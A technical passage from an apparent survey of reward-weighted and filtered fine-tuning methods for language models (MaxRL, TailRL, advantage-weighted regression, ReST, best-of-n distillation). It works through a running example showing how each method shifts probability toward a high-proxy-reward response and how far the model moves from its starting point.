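
p ≥ a · ( 1 + E_filtered[ log( policy(y)/reference(y) ) ] ).

The only part of the bound that training can change is E_filtered[log policy(y)], the ordinary fine-tuning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su et al., 2025) includes the constants that this kind of argument usually drops. Dropping them doesn't change which policy maximizes the bound, but it makes the inequality trivial, because a success rate is never negative and the average log-probability of a response is never positive.

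The inequality u ≥ 1 + log u holds with equality only at u = 1. The bound therefore equals the true success rate when the policy is still the reference model, and loosens as the policy moves away from it. At the filtered distribution, the true rate is 1 and the bound is a(1 − log a), which is 0.85 for a = 0.5, but only 0.20 for a = 0.05 and 0.06 for a = 0.01. The bound is loosest for strict filters on hard problems, where developers most want an improvement. In the running example, a policy that always answers B always passes, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives the accepted responses C and D zero probability.

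A policy can be good even when the bound is loose. The general EM bound, applied to the same fine-tuning loss, guarantees p ≥ exp(−D(filtered || policy)), and the right-hand side equals 1 when the policy matches the filtered distribution exactly. With a deterministic filter and a flexible enough model, frozen data are enough to reach perfect success on the training prompts.

When success is noisy, however, even perfect fine-tuning on successful samples can fall short of the best policy. Qin and Springenberg consider a choice between pulling left, which succeeds half the time, and pulling right, which always succeeds. If the reference policy chooses evenly, two thirds of its successes come from pulling right. Perfect fine-tuning on those successes gives a success rate of 0.83, compared with 1 for always pulling right.

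Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, multiplies each accepted example's loss by q(y)/reference(y), where q is a delayed copy of the policy being trained. The bound tightens as q approaches the policy. In the two-action example, the weights make the old data equivalent to new samples from q, so the probability of pulling right would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 and then 0.89 if q were updated to match the policy after each perfect fit. Large weights make the gradient noisy, so the method clips or smooths them. They report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1% on the science benchmark GPQA, both better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. However, when every accepted response is certain to pass, a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would always succeed even without the weights, so the improvement on such tasks more likely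 comes from how the weights affect an imperfect fit.

Zhu and colleagues apply the framework to Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights each example by the model's current probability of producing it. They claim that DFT has a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, but their proof drops constants that differ between the two bounds. With the constants restored, the claim fails in the running example. At the start of training, ordinary fine-tuning's bound equals the success rate of 0.50, while DFT's bound is 0.45.

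Their warning about drift is better supported. Weighting by the model's own probability favors accepted responses that are already common, and each update strengthens that preference. In the running example, the first DFT target gives B a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.60 under plain filtering. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and found that DFT lowered average accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4% and importance weighting to 36.3%. DFT with a KL penalty toward the starting model reached 42.0%. These experiments used existing answers rather than the model's own accepted samples, so they test the weighting more than the filtering.

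### MaxRL: filtering as a mixture of pass@k objectives

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* starts from fresh samples again and gives the finite-sample objective a useful interpretation. Let pass@k be the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating the series for log p gives

∇log p = Σ (1/k) · ∇pass@k, summed over k ≥ 1.

Maximizing the log of the success probability therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the chances of at least one success in k samples, with weight 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Averaging gradients over the successes among N samples gives, in expectation, the gradient of the first N terms of this sum. Drawing more samples thus changes the objective as well as reducing noise, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

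This method, MaxRL, has the same basic estimator as the filtering that Davis and Recht analyze. The practical version also subtracts a baseline, so failed samples do affect the update. It sets

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group mean.

If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 7 and each wrong answer gets −1. Under GRPO, these values are 2.65 and −0.38. The ratio between them is the same, so only the prompt's overall weight differs. Because the implementation skips groups with no successes, subtracting the baseline reduces the objective from N terms to N − 1.

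The first experiment used image classification, where maximum likelihood can be computed exactly for comparison. A ResNet-50 received a reward of 1 for naming the correct ImageNet class and 0 otherwise. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE barely improved from its low initial success rate.

In the second experiment, a transformer with about 3 million parameters was trained on a million different mazes, using 4 to 128 samples per maze. MaxRL with 4 samples outperformed RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128, at every k tested. In a third experiment, a 360-million-parameter model was trained for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a fixed set of grade-school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 epochs. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them at about 30 epochs and reached a higher peak, and its pass@k fell much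 less.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples at inference than GRPO.

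These results are good evidence that prompt weighting matters, because all the methods trained on fresh samples and differed mainly in the advantage formula. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) treats the logarithm as one member of a family of objectives that weight each prompt by p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives the logarithm, and larger values favor hard prompts even more. With one success in eight samples, the update multiplies that success's gradient by 1/8 at γ = 0, by 1 at γ = 1 and by 4.5 at γ = 2.

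A large multiplier on a single success makes the update noisy. It is also wasteful if the prompt responds weakly to training or has little weight in the final evaluation. In a theoretical analysis that assumes prompts don't interfere with one another, Zheng finds that the best γ depends on all of these factors and can be below 1. Zheng also warns that changing γ changes the length of the update, so when objectives are compared at a single learning rate, one can look better only because it takes a longer step.

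### Extending the logarithm to non-binary rewards

MaxRL needs a 0/1 reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extend it in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* by turning a reward between 0 and 1 into many pass/fail tests, one for each threshold t. Expected reward is the average over thresholds of the probability of exceeding t. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm instead:

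J = ∫ log P(reward > t) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

For a 0/1 reward, every threshold below 1 defines the same test, so J reduces to log p. In general, the gradient of J is the sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of the expected best-of-k reward. With a group of N samples, training follows the first N terms of that sum, as in MaxRL.

At each threshold, one unit of credit is split equally among the samples that exceed it, and a sample's weight is its total credit over all the thresholds. In the running example, halving the proxy rewards puts them between 0 and 1. Suppose four samples are A, A, B and D, with scaled rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. B and D split the credit for thresholds below 0.5, so each gets 0.25. Only D exceeds the thresholds above 0.5, so it gets the remaining 0.5, for a total of 0.75. D's weight is therefore three times B's, although its reward is only twice as large. With unlimited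 samples, D's weight would be 11 times B's, because only 5% of samples exceed the thresholds above 0.5.

This emphasis helps when rare high scores reflect real quality. On a code optimization task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that TailRL's best of 1,024 samples achieved a 7.7-fold speedup, while models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up just copying the input. On a task of locating items on a screen, TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1,024 with 128 to 256 times fewer samples at inference.

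Unlike best-of-n selection, TailRL is sensitive to the spacing of rewards, and changing the distribution of thresholds is equivalent to transforming the rewards. Because TailRL emphasizes rare high scores, it also depends more on their accuracy, and in the running example the rare response with the 11-fold weight is the exploit.

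## Weighting samples by reward

A filter gives every accepted response the same weight, so an excellent response counts no more than an adequate one. Reward-weighted regression instead weights each sample by a function of its reward. That function determines the target, and two functions that rank responses identically can lead to different policies.

### One round with the raw reward

The simplest weight is the reward itself. One round draws samples from the current policy and fits a new policy by maximizing

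E_policy[ reward(y) · log new(y) ].

If the fit is perfect, the result is

new(y) = policy(y) · reward(y) / E_policy[reward].

In the running example, starting from the reference model, the products sum to 0.55, which is the old mean reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
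| C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The mean proxy reward rises from 0.55 to 1.18 and the mean true reward from 0.40 to 0.64, at a KL distance of 0.72 nats. The new mean proxy reward is E[reward²]/E[reward], so the gain equals the old variance divided by the old mean, or 0.35/0.55 = 0.63. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* uses this variance to show that an exact round improves the policy unless all the actions the policy takes are equally good.

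The same loss works on a fixed dataset. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) justifies it with the same kind of lower bound as for filtered data, but for any non-negative reward. With its constants included, the bound is

E_policy[reward] ≥ E_reference[ reward(y) · (1 + log( policy(y)/reference(y) )) ].

For the new policy in the table, the right side is 0.95 and the true mean is 1.18. The paper applies the method to whole conversations and multiplies the log-probability of every action by the conversation's single reward, so a poor question in a successful conversation gets as much credit as a good one.

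### Three weights and an added constant

Recent versions mostly use an exponential weight, either exp(reward/β) or exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the reward minus the prompt's mean reward. Weighting by exp(advantage/β) is called advantage-weighted regression, a name Neumann and Peters used in 2008. In 2019, Peng and colleagues adapted reward-weighted regression to deep networks and previously collected data.

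The table shows one perfect fit with each weight. Its last column repeats the calculation after adding 1 to all four rewards.

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Mean true reward | Mean true reward after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| exp(reward/β), β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| exp(advantage/β), β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

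The raw reward looks better here only because A's score happens to be zero. A reward model trained on comparisons learns differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score changes none of the model's predictions but raises A's probability from 0 to 0.32.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that adding a constant k to every reward adds k · D(reference || policy) to the loss, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model that supplied the samples. The new target is a mixture of the raw-weighted distribution and the reference model, in the ratio of the mean reward to k. At k = 1, the mixture is 35% raw-weighted distribution and 65% reference model. Subtracting a constant pushes the policy away from the reference model, and once a weight becomes negative, the loss has no lower bound.

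A policy gradient with a baseline also subtracts a constant from the reward, but this doesn't change its average update. The policy and the sampling distribution are identical when the samples are drawn, so the gradient of the divergence between them is zero. For the same reason, the constant doesn't change the first step of a raw-weighted fit on average. It starts to matter when the fit continues on old samples and the policy moves away from the sampling distribution.

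With exponential weights, adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards has no effect if the weights are normalized within each prompt. But many implementations don't normalize, and some prompts receive higher scores than others whatever the response. If every response to one prompt scores 5 points higher, that prompt gets 148 times the weight at β = 1. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward prevents this, though prompts whose rewards vary more still get somewhat more total weight. In the running example, the average weight is 1.21, compared with 1 for a prompt on which all responses tie.

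*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) removes this difference too, by applying a softmax to the advantages so that each prompt's weights sum to one. This changes the target slightly, because softmax weights averaged over groups of n samples reproduce soft best-of-n rather than the tilted distribution.

Some recipes also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so the effective β is β times that standard deviation. In the running example the standard deviation is 0.59, so a nominal β of 1 acts like 0.59. D's probability rises to 0.33, and the mean true reward falls to 0.22. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives an equally strong tilt to a group whose rewards differ by only a thousandth of a point.

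Exponential weights are also never negative. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), which trains image generators, identifies this as the main difference from a policy gradient. For a sample of A, which has an advantage of −0.55, a policy gradient lowers the log-probability, while advantage-weighted regression raises it with a weight of 0.58. A becomes less common only because better responses in the data have larger weights and total probability is fixed. If all four samples in a group are A, which happens 6% of the time, each has an advantage of zero relative to the group and a weight of 1, so the model trains on the useless response, whereas GRPO would skip the group. To address this, the distillation paper adds a separate loss term that lowers the probability of incorrect responses.

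### Why exponential weights favor long shots

Each exact round of exponential weighting is an EM round with w = exp(reward/β), so it cannot lower log E_policy[exp(reward/β)]. Multiplying by β puts this objective in units of reward:

U = β · log E_policy[ exp(reward/β) ].

When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, U is approximately the mean reward plus the variance divided by 2β. The objective therefore favors variable rewards, and more strongly as β shrinks. As β approaches zero, U approaches the highest reward the policy ever gets. Training can raise U because its average is taken over the policy being trained, unlike the average in the ceiling on the KL-regularized objective.

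*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* gives a simple example in which this reverses a ranking. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. The table compares a policy that always takes the safe action with one that always takes the risky action.

| β | U, safe policy | U, risky policy |
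|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.89 |

The risky action ranks higher when β is below 1/log 2, or about 1.44. At β = 1, each round multiplies its odds by 1.15, even though its average payoff is a third lower than the other action's.

For a language model, this matters in practice when the same response can receive different scores, for example from different annotators or from a judge model that samples its verdict. A response with mixed scores then gets more weight than a reliably good one. Averaging several scores before taking the exponential reduces the problem. With exact averages, the weights at β = 1 would be exp(1) = 2.72 for the safe action and exp(0.67) = 1.95 for the risky one, so the safe action would correctly get more weight. If every response has a fixed score, risk-seeking affects only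 how a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the optimum.

Some developers want this preference. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the objective to encourage exploration, because it gives weight to all high-reward outcomes rather than just the most probable one. *DecompRL* (2026) uses a version for code generation and finds that, with a well-chosen β, this version closely approximates the average of pass@1, pass@10, pass@100 and pass@1000. Such an objective makes sense when a program will test many samples and keep one that works, but less sense for an assistant that gives each user one answer.

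With a 0/1 reward, the objective also connects expected reward to the logarithmic objective of filtering, as *CurveRL* (2026) shows. If p is the probability of success on a prompt, the gradient is

∇log E_policy[exp(reward/β)] = ∇p / ( p + 1/(exp(1/β) − 1) ).

At β = 1, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets 2.5 times the weight of one with a 90% success rate. The ratio is 54 at β = 0.2 and 90 under log p. *CurveRL* concludes that no such objective is inherently preferable without a specific design goal, which is close to Davis and Recht's view of the logarithm.

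Estimating the objective takes many samples. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) notes that the logarithm biases sample-based value estimates. In the running example at β = 1, the logarithm of a single sample's weight is its reward, which averages 0.55, while the objective's true value is 0.74. With very few samples, the estimate loses much of the extra weight on rare high rewards that motivated the objective.

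### When raw-reward weighting reaches the best policy

The convergence proof in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* concerns raw-reward weighting for an agent that acts over several steps. The update is

new(a|s) = policy(a|s) · Q(s, a) / V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its average over the policy's actions. For a single response, these are the reward and the mean reward.

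The theorem states that repeating this update makes the expected return in every state converge to the best achievable value, and concentrates the policy on optimal actions. It assumes that:

- all rewards are strictly positive;
- the starting policy gives every action some probability;
- the policy can take any form, and each round computes the update exactly with the current policy's values;
- the sets of states and actions are compact, the rewards, transitions and starting policy satisfy continuity conditions, and future rewards are discounted.

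The central step of the proof compares a worse action with an optimal one. Each round multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of their values. The value ratio eventually stays below a constant smaller than one, so the worse action's probability shrinks geometrically. With finitely many states and actions, the error after n rounds is at most proportional to αⁿ, where α = 2λ/(0.9 + 1.1λ) and λ is the largest ratio of a suboptimal action's value to the best value in the same state. Convergence can be slower when actions are continuous.

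Language models meet some of these conditions. With a length limit, the set of responses is finite, and a softmax output gives every response a positive probability unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. They most clearly fail the requirement of an exact update. A network shares its parameters across all prompts, so raising one response's probability changes others, and training uses only a few samples per prompt. Under the theorem, a correct response with a probability of one in a million eventually dominates, but 16 samples will almost certainly not include it. A perfect fit to those samples would reduce its probability to zero.

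The requirement that rewards be strictly positive also fails, because verifiers give zeros and reward-model scores can be negative with no known minimum. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this but slows convergence, as Dayan and Hinton already observed. In the running example, the odds of B against D halve each round. With 10 added to every reward, they fall by only a twelfth each round.

Even if every condition held, the optimum in question would be the proxy's, which in the running example means always giving D.

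### How small β wastes samples

When a few samples have most of the weight, the others contribute little to the fit. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average about as precise. It equals the actual number when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight dominates.

Suppose a batch of eight responses has rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weights for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the effective sample size is 19.5²/80.8 = 4.7. At β = 0.25, the weights are 1, 54.6 and 2,981. The top response then has 95% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 1.1, so the developer generates, scores and trains on eight responses but learns about as much as from one.

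With many samples from the reference model, the effective fraction approaches E[w]²/E[w²]. The table gives it for the running example.

| Weight | Target probability of D | Effective samples per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.18 | 465 |
| exp(reward/β), β = 1 | 0.18 | 668 |
| exp(reward/β), β = 0.5 | 0.42 | 247 |
| exp(reward/β), β = 0.25 | 0.86 | 68 |
| exp(reward/β), β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 50 |

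The fraction levels off at 5% because D makes up 5% of the samples. Under real reward models, the top response is rarely this common, so the effective fraction usually falls much lower. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective fraction is exp(−s²/β²) and the tilted distribution's KL distance is s²/(2β²). The fraction is therefore exp(−2 · KL), so each additional nat of KL requires about 7.4 times as many samples to keep the same effective sample size.

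| β | KL distance, nats | Samples needed per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| s/2 | 2.0 | 55 |
| s/3 | 4.5 | 8,100 |

For comparison, best-of-n needs about 244 draws per selected response to reach a KL distance of 4.5 nats. A strict filter needs exp(KL) draws per accepted response, or 90 at that distance. No weighting scheme has a higher effective fraction than a filter at the same KL distance. The tilted distribution gets the most proxy reward for a given distance, but reweighting a fixed batch is an inefficient way to reach it. Policy gradients avoid much of this inefficiency by moving in small steps and sampling from the updated policy.

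### Accepting samples instead of weighting them

Strict rejection sampling reaches the same target without weights. For the tilted distribution, it accepts each sample with probability

exp( (reward(y) − maximum reward)/β ).

The probability of drawing and accepting a response is then proportional to reference(y) · exp(reward(y)/β), so the accepted samples follow the tilted distribution.

Accepting or rejecting samples discards more information than weighting them. In the running example at β = 1, 283 of 1,000 samples are accepted, while weighting gives an effective sample size of 668. At β = 0.25, the figures are 58 and 68. But the accepted set is smaller, so training on it takes less compute, and it works with losses that don't support sample weights.

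In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used rejection sampling to choose responses for preference training. For each prompt, they drew 64 candidates from a fine-tuned model and accepted eight, estimating the maximum reward from the candidates not yet accepted. A reward model labeled pairs of the accepted responses, and they trained on those pairs with losses such as DPO's. The reward was the log-odds that a response beats a fixed baseline response. They set β to 0.5, which makes the acceptance weight the square of the odds, so a response with three-to-one odds is nine times as likely to be accepted as one with even odds.

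The method only approximates the tilted distribution, because it has just 64 candidates and never accepts one twice. It keeps eight of them, which are the highest-reward eight as β approaches zero and closer to a random eight as β grows. On a summarization task, β = 0.5 did best among 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so keeping only the top eight was not optimal, even when measured by the proxy reward used for selection.

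The table shows a 770-million-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's reference responses for each source of pairs, with the loss held fixed. A larger "gold" reward model judged the responses.

| Source of training pairs | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 76.1% | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuned model's samples | 78.1% | 58.7% |
| Samples after statistical rejection | 82.2% | 59.2% |

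On dialogue, nearly all the gain came from using the model's own samples and a reward model, while on summarization most of it came from rejection. The benefit of rejection was clearer in human ratings. Raters chose the summary from the rejection-sampled version 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the version using unfiltered samples and 21% for the one using existing comparisons. For dialogue, they chose the three versions 31%, 22% and 15% of the time, respectively.

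These results don't test weighted maximum likelihood. The pair loss has its own coefficient, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.05, so the trained model's target may not match the distribution the pairs came from. In their setup, rejection mainly determines which responses the loss compares.

### A recent use in conversation training

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used advantage-weighted regression to teach a model to ask for missing information. They removed details from real user queries and had a stronger model, GLM-5.1, propose several questions at each point in a conversation. A simulated user answered them. Each question's reward combined the information it recovered with an estimate of how complete the final answer would be. They standardized the rewards within each group of questions and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with weights exp(advantage/β). For comparison,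 they fine-tuned the same model only on the highest-reward conversations.

| Measure | Untrained model | Highest-reward conversations | Weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the goal is unclear | 1.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Asks when goal and details are missing | 2.0% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Asks when the query is complete | 1.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |

Weighted regression also recovered more information per question, 0.87 items compared with 0.80 when both goal and details were missing. Its advantage is consistent but modest. Each row covers 250 queries, so the difference between 82.0% and 88.4% is 16 queries, about twice the sampling error. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on this data with either method. Weighted regression also trained on every candidate question, unlike the other method, so its gain may not come from the weights alone.

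Zhang and colleagues derive their loss from a KL penalty toward the reference policy and deny that the method imitates GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 supplied every candidate, so the target is GLM-5.1's distribution of questions, reweighted by advantage, rather than Qwen's. Questions that recover nothing are supposed to serve as negative examples, but an exponential weight is always positive, so they act as weaker positive examples instead. At β = 1, a question one standard deviation below its group's mean has a weight of 0.37.

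## Repeating the loop: how distance from the starting model grows

A developer can calculate in advance how far one perfect round of filtering or weighting moves a model. Recipes such as ReST-EM and J-BOND repeat the round, each time sampling from a model that earlier rounds have changed. The model's final distance from its starting point then depends on the kind of weight and the number of rounds.

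### What T perfect rounds do

Suppose every round fits its target exactly. A round multiplies the current policy by the weight w and normalizes, so after T rounds

policy_T(y) = reference(y) · w(y)^T / E_reference[w^T].

With w = exp(reward/β), the weight after T rounds is exp(T · reward/β). This equals a single round with β/T, so ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same distribution as one round at β = 0.1. When the weight is the raw reward, a response that scores twice as high as another doubles its probability relative to the other every round. With a fixed 0/1 filter, every response that passes the first round passes again, so w^T equals w and later rounds don't change the distribution.

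Best-of-n needs a separate argument because it weights each response by its rank among the current policy's samples, and those ranks shift as the policy improves. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of n samples that were each already the best of n is the same as taking the best of n² original samples. T rounds of best-of-n distillation therefore give best-of-n^T, so five rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-1,024.

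In the running example, three of the methods give the exploit D nearly the same probability after one round and then separate.

| Weight | D, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | KL distance after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.99 |
| exp(reward), β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Filter, proxy at least 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

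The distances also grow at different rates. If rewards are normally distributed, the tilted distribution's KL distance is proportional to 1/β², so T rounds of exponential weighting move the model T² times as far as one round does. Repeated best-of-n adds about log n nats per round (1.39 nats for n = 4) once n^T is large, until the best response has nearly all the probability. This fits the linear growth in KL that Sessa and colleagues measured for J-BOND.

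A repeated filter saturates only if its standard stays fixed. Keeping the top 10% of each round's samples raises the standard every round, so after T rounds only the top 0.1^T of the reference model's responses remain, and each round adds 2.30 nats of KL divergence from that model. A noisy filter also keeps moving the policy, because it weights each response by a probability of acceptance between 0 and 1.

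### Where the restraint lies

A KL-regularized policy gradient at β = 1 would leave D at 0.18 however long it ran, because its penalty always measures distance from the original model. Repeated weighting has no such penalty. It uses the reference model only to generate the first batch of samples, so a given policy receives the same update whether it is 0.1 or 3 nats from where it started. Only n, the threshold, β and the number of rounds limit how far the policy moves. A penalized policy gradient also stops being held near the original model if developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. T such stages, each run to its optimum, also produce the optimal policy for a penalty coefficient of β/T.

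Real runs with a fixed filter still improve after the first round, because no round fits its target perfectly. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by training on 2,000 correct solutions per round, one per question, and replacing the whole dataset each time. The accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on grade-school mathematics rose from 41.9% to 52.5% in the first round, then to 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6%. The last two gains are smaller than the sampling error on 500 test questions, which is about two percentage points. A 9-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 points in its first round and 1.3 in the next two combined.

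Extra rounds can still improve a model more than extra samples. Singh and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model on three times the usual number of solutions in a single round, and it reached 40.3% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. On the coding benchmark APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, the second round lowered test performance while training performance kept rising, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

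### Choices that change the target

The table shows how some common choices affect the running example under raw-reward weighting, again with perfect fits.

| Choice | D's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| Sample only from the reference model | 0.18 |
| Sample from the current model | 1.00 |
| Current model, plus an equal share of reference samples, all weighted by reward | 0.61 |
| Reward-weighted current samples, plus an equal share of unweighted reference samples | 0.33 |
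| Sample from the current model, stop after three rounds | 0.47 |

The weights compound across rounds only when each round's samples come from the updated model. Extra samples from the frozen reference model only make the one-round fit more accurate.

**Restart or continue.** Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied ReST, the predecessor of ReST-EM, to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. ReST continues from the latest model in each round, while ReST-EM fine-tunes the original base model every time. Restarting from the base model doesn't change the exact target, because the samples come from the latest model either way. Five perfect rounds of raw-reward weighting would take D to 0.78 even with restarts. Restarting matters because fits are imperfect. It keeps gradient steps from accumulating, along with any side effects on behavior that the training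 data don't cover.

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the base model with continuing from the latest checkpoint on code. Performance on APPS was similar, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training data. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also reports that starting from an already fine-tuned checkpoint gave, on average, only 96% of the performance of starting from the base model. Both are single comparisons, and Costello and colleagues got their gains while continuing from the latest checkpoint.

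ReST reuses each batch of samples several times with a rising reward threshold, such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The later datasets are small and easy to overfit, so ReST starts each fit from the previous model and lowers the learning rate. If the model fit each dataset perfectly, only the last threshold would matter, because every sample that passes 0.99 also passes 0.7. The earlier steps move the model gradually toward that last dataset. On German-to-English translation, the average proxy reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one batch and 83.1 after a second, although human raters preferred the models trained on one batch. Singh and colleagues note that with a 0/1 reward, every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same samples, so raising the threshold has no effect.

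**Old data.** ReST also keeps the original human translations in the mix and filters them along with the new samples. If λ is the share of new samples, the target is proportional to

[ (1 − λ) · original(y) + λ · current(y) ] · accepted(y).

Including old data in every round pulls the model back toward its starting point, though filtering or weighting that data weakens the pull. If unweighted reference samples make up a share 1 − λ of the training data, no response can fall below 1 − λ times its reference probability, so D(reference || policy) cannot exceed log(1/(1 − λ)), or 0.69 nats for an even mix. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes the case where old and new data concern different tasks, using a model with one peak for old behavior and one for new. Fitting this model to new data alone with forward KL drives the old peak's weight to zero,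 even though the model could represent both peaks.

**An explicit KL term.** A penalty toward the original reference model gives repeated rounds a destination. Suppose each round maximizes

E_policy[reward] − β₁ · D(policy || previous) − β₂ · D(policy || reference).

The first penalty alone would produce ordinary exponential weighting. With both penalties, the rounds converge to the tilted distribution for β₂. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the first three rounds produce the tilted distributions for β = 2, 1.33 and 1.14. Later rounds approach the one for β = 1, and D never exceeds 0.18.

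Penalizing the policy's distance from a moving anchor only slows its drift. Sessa and colleagues added this penalty to J-BOND and found that larger coefficients made the policy move away from the reference model more slowly and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. Updating the anchor gradually instead of every 50 steps gave the same reward at a significantly lower KL.

The number of rounds controls the strength of optimization, as n and 1/β do. Sessa and colleagues found that repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 distillation followed essentially the same curve of reward against KL as single distillations with n = 4, 8 and 16. A developer can therefore choose the distance during the run, by deciding when to stop, instead of fixing n beforehand. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to repetition that keeps best-of-n at inference, with a fixed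 n, and trains the model to produce good candidates for it.

### Measuring the distance of a trained model

Formulas such as −log a for a filter give the target's distance from the starting model. The trained model may have stopped short of the target or overfitted its samples, so its distance must be measured separately. The K1 estimate does this by sampling responses from the fine-tuned model, scoring each one under both models, and averaging the log-ratios. It takes one scoring pass per model and doesn't require access to the reward. After two rounds of raw-reward weighting in the running example, B and C each have a log-ratio of 0.43 and D has 1.82. Their average under the fine-tuned model is 0.86 nats, with a standard error of about 0.06 for 100 samples.

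The KL estimate must use probabilities from the distribution that produced the samples, so a model sampled at temperature 0.7 must also be scored at 0.7. A small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a full response, since 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats over 500 tokens. Computing the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position and summing it along the sampled response gives a less noisy estimate with the same average. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) uses full-vocabulary divergences for this reason.

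The K3 estimator, popular as a training penalty, can give a value that is far too low here. If a model fits the filter "proxy at least 1" perfectly, every response it gives is twice as likely as before, so the plain log-ratio is 0.69 on every sample, which is the correct value. K3 instead gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.69 = 0.19. The extra term, 0.5 − 1 in this case, averages to zero only if the samples include responses the policy now almost never gives, and they hardly ever do.

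Estimating the opposite divergence, D(reference || policy), requires samples from the reference model. This divergence can be far larger, and for a perfect filter it is infinite. The best-known study of distance and forgetting uses this version.

### RL's Razor

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy training, which means training a model on its own current samples, causes less forgetting because it finds solutions closer to the starting model.

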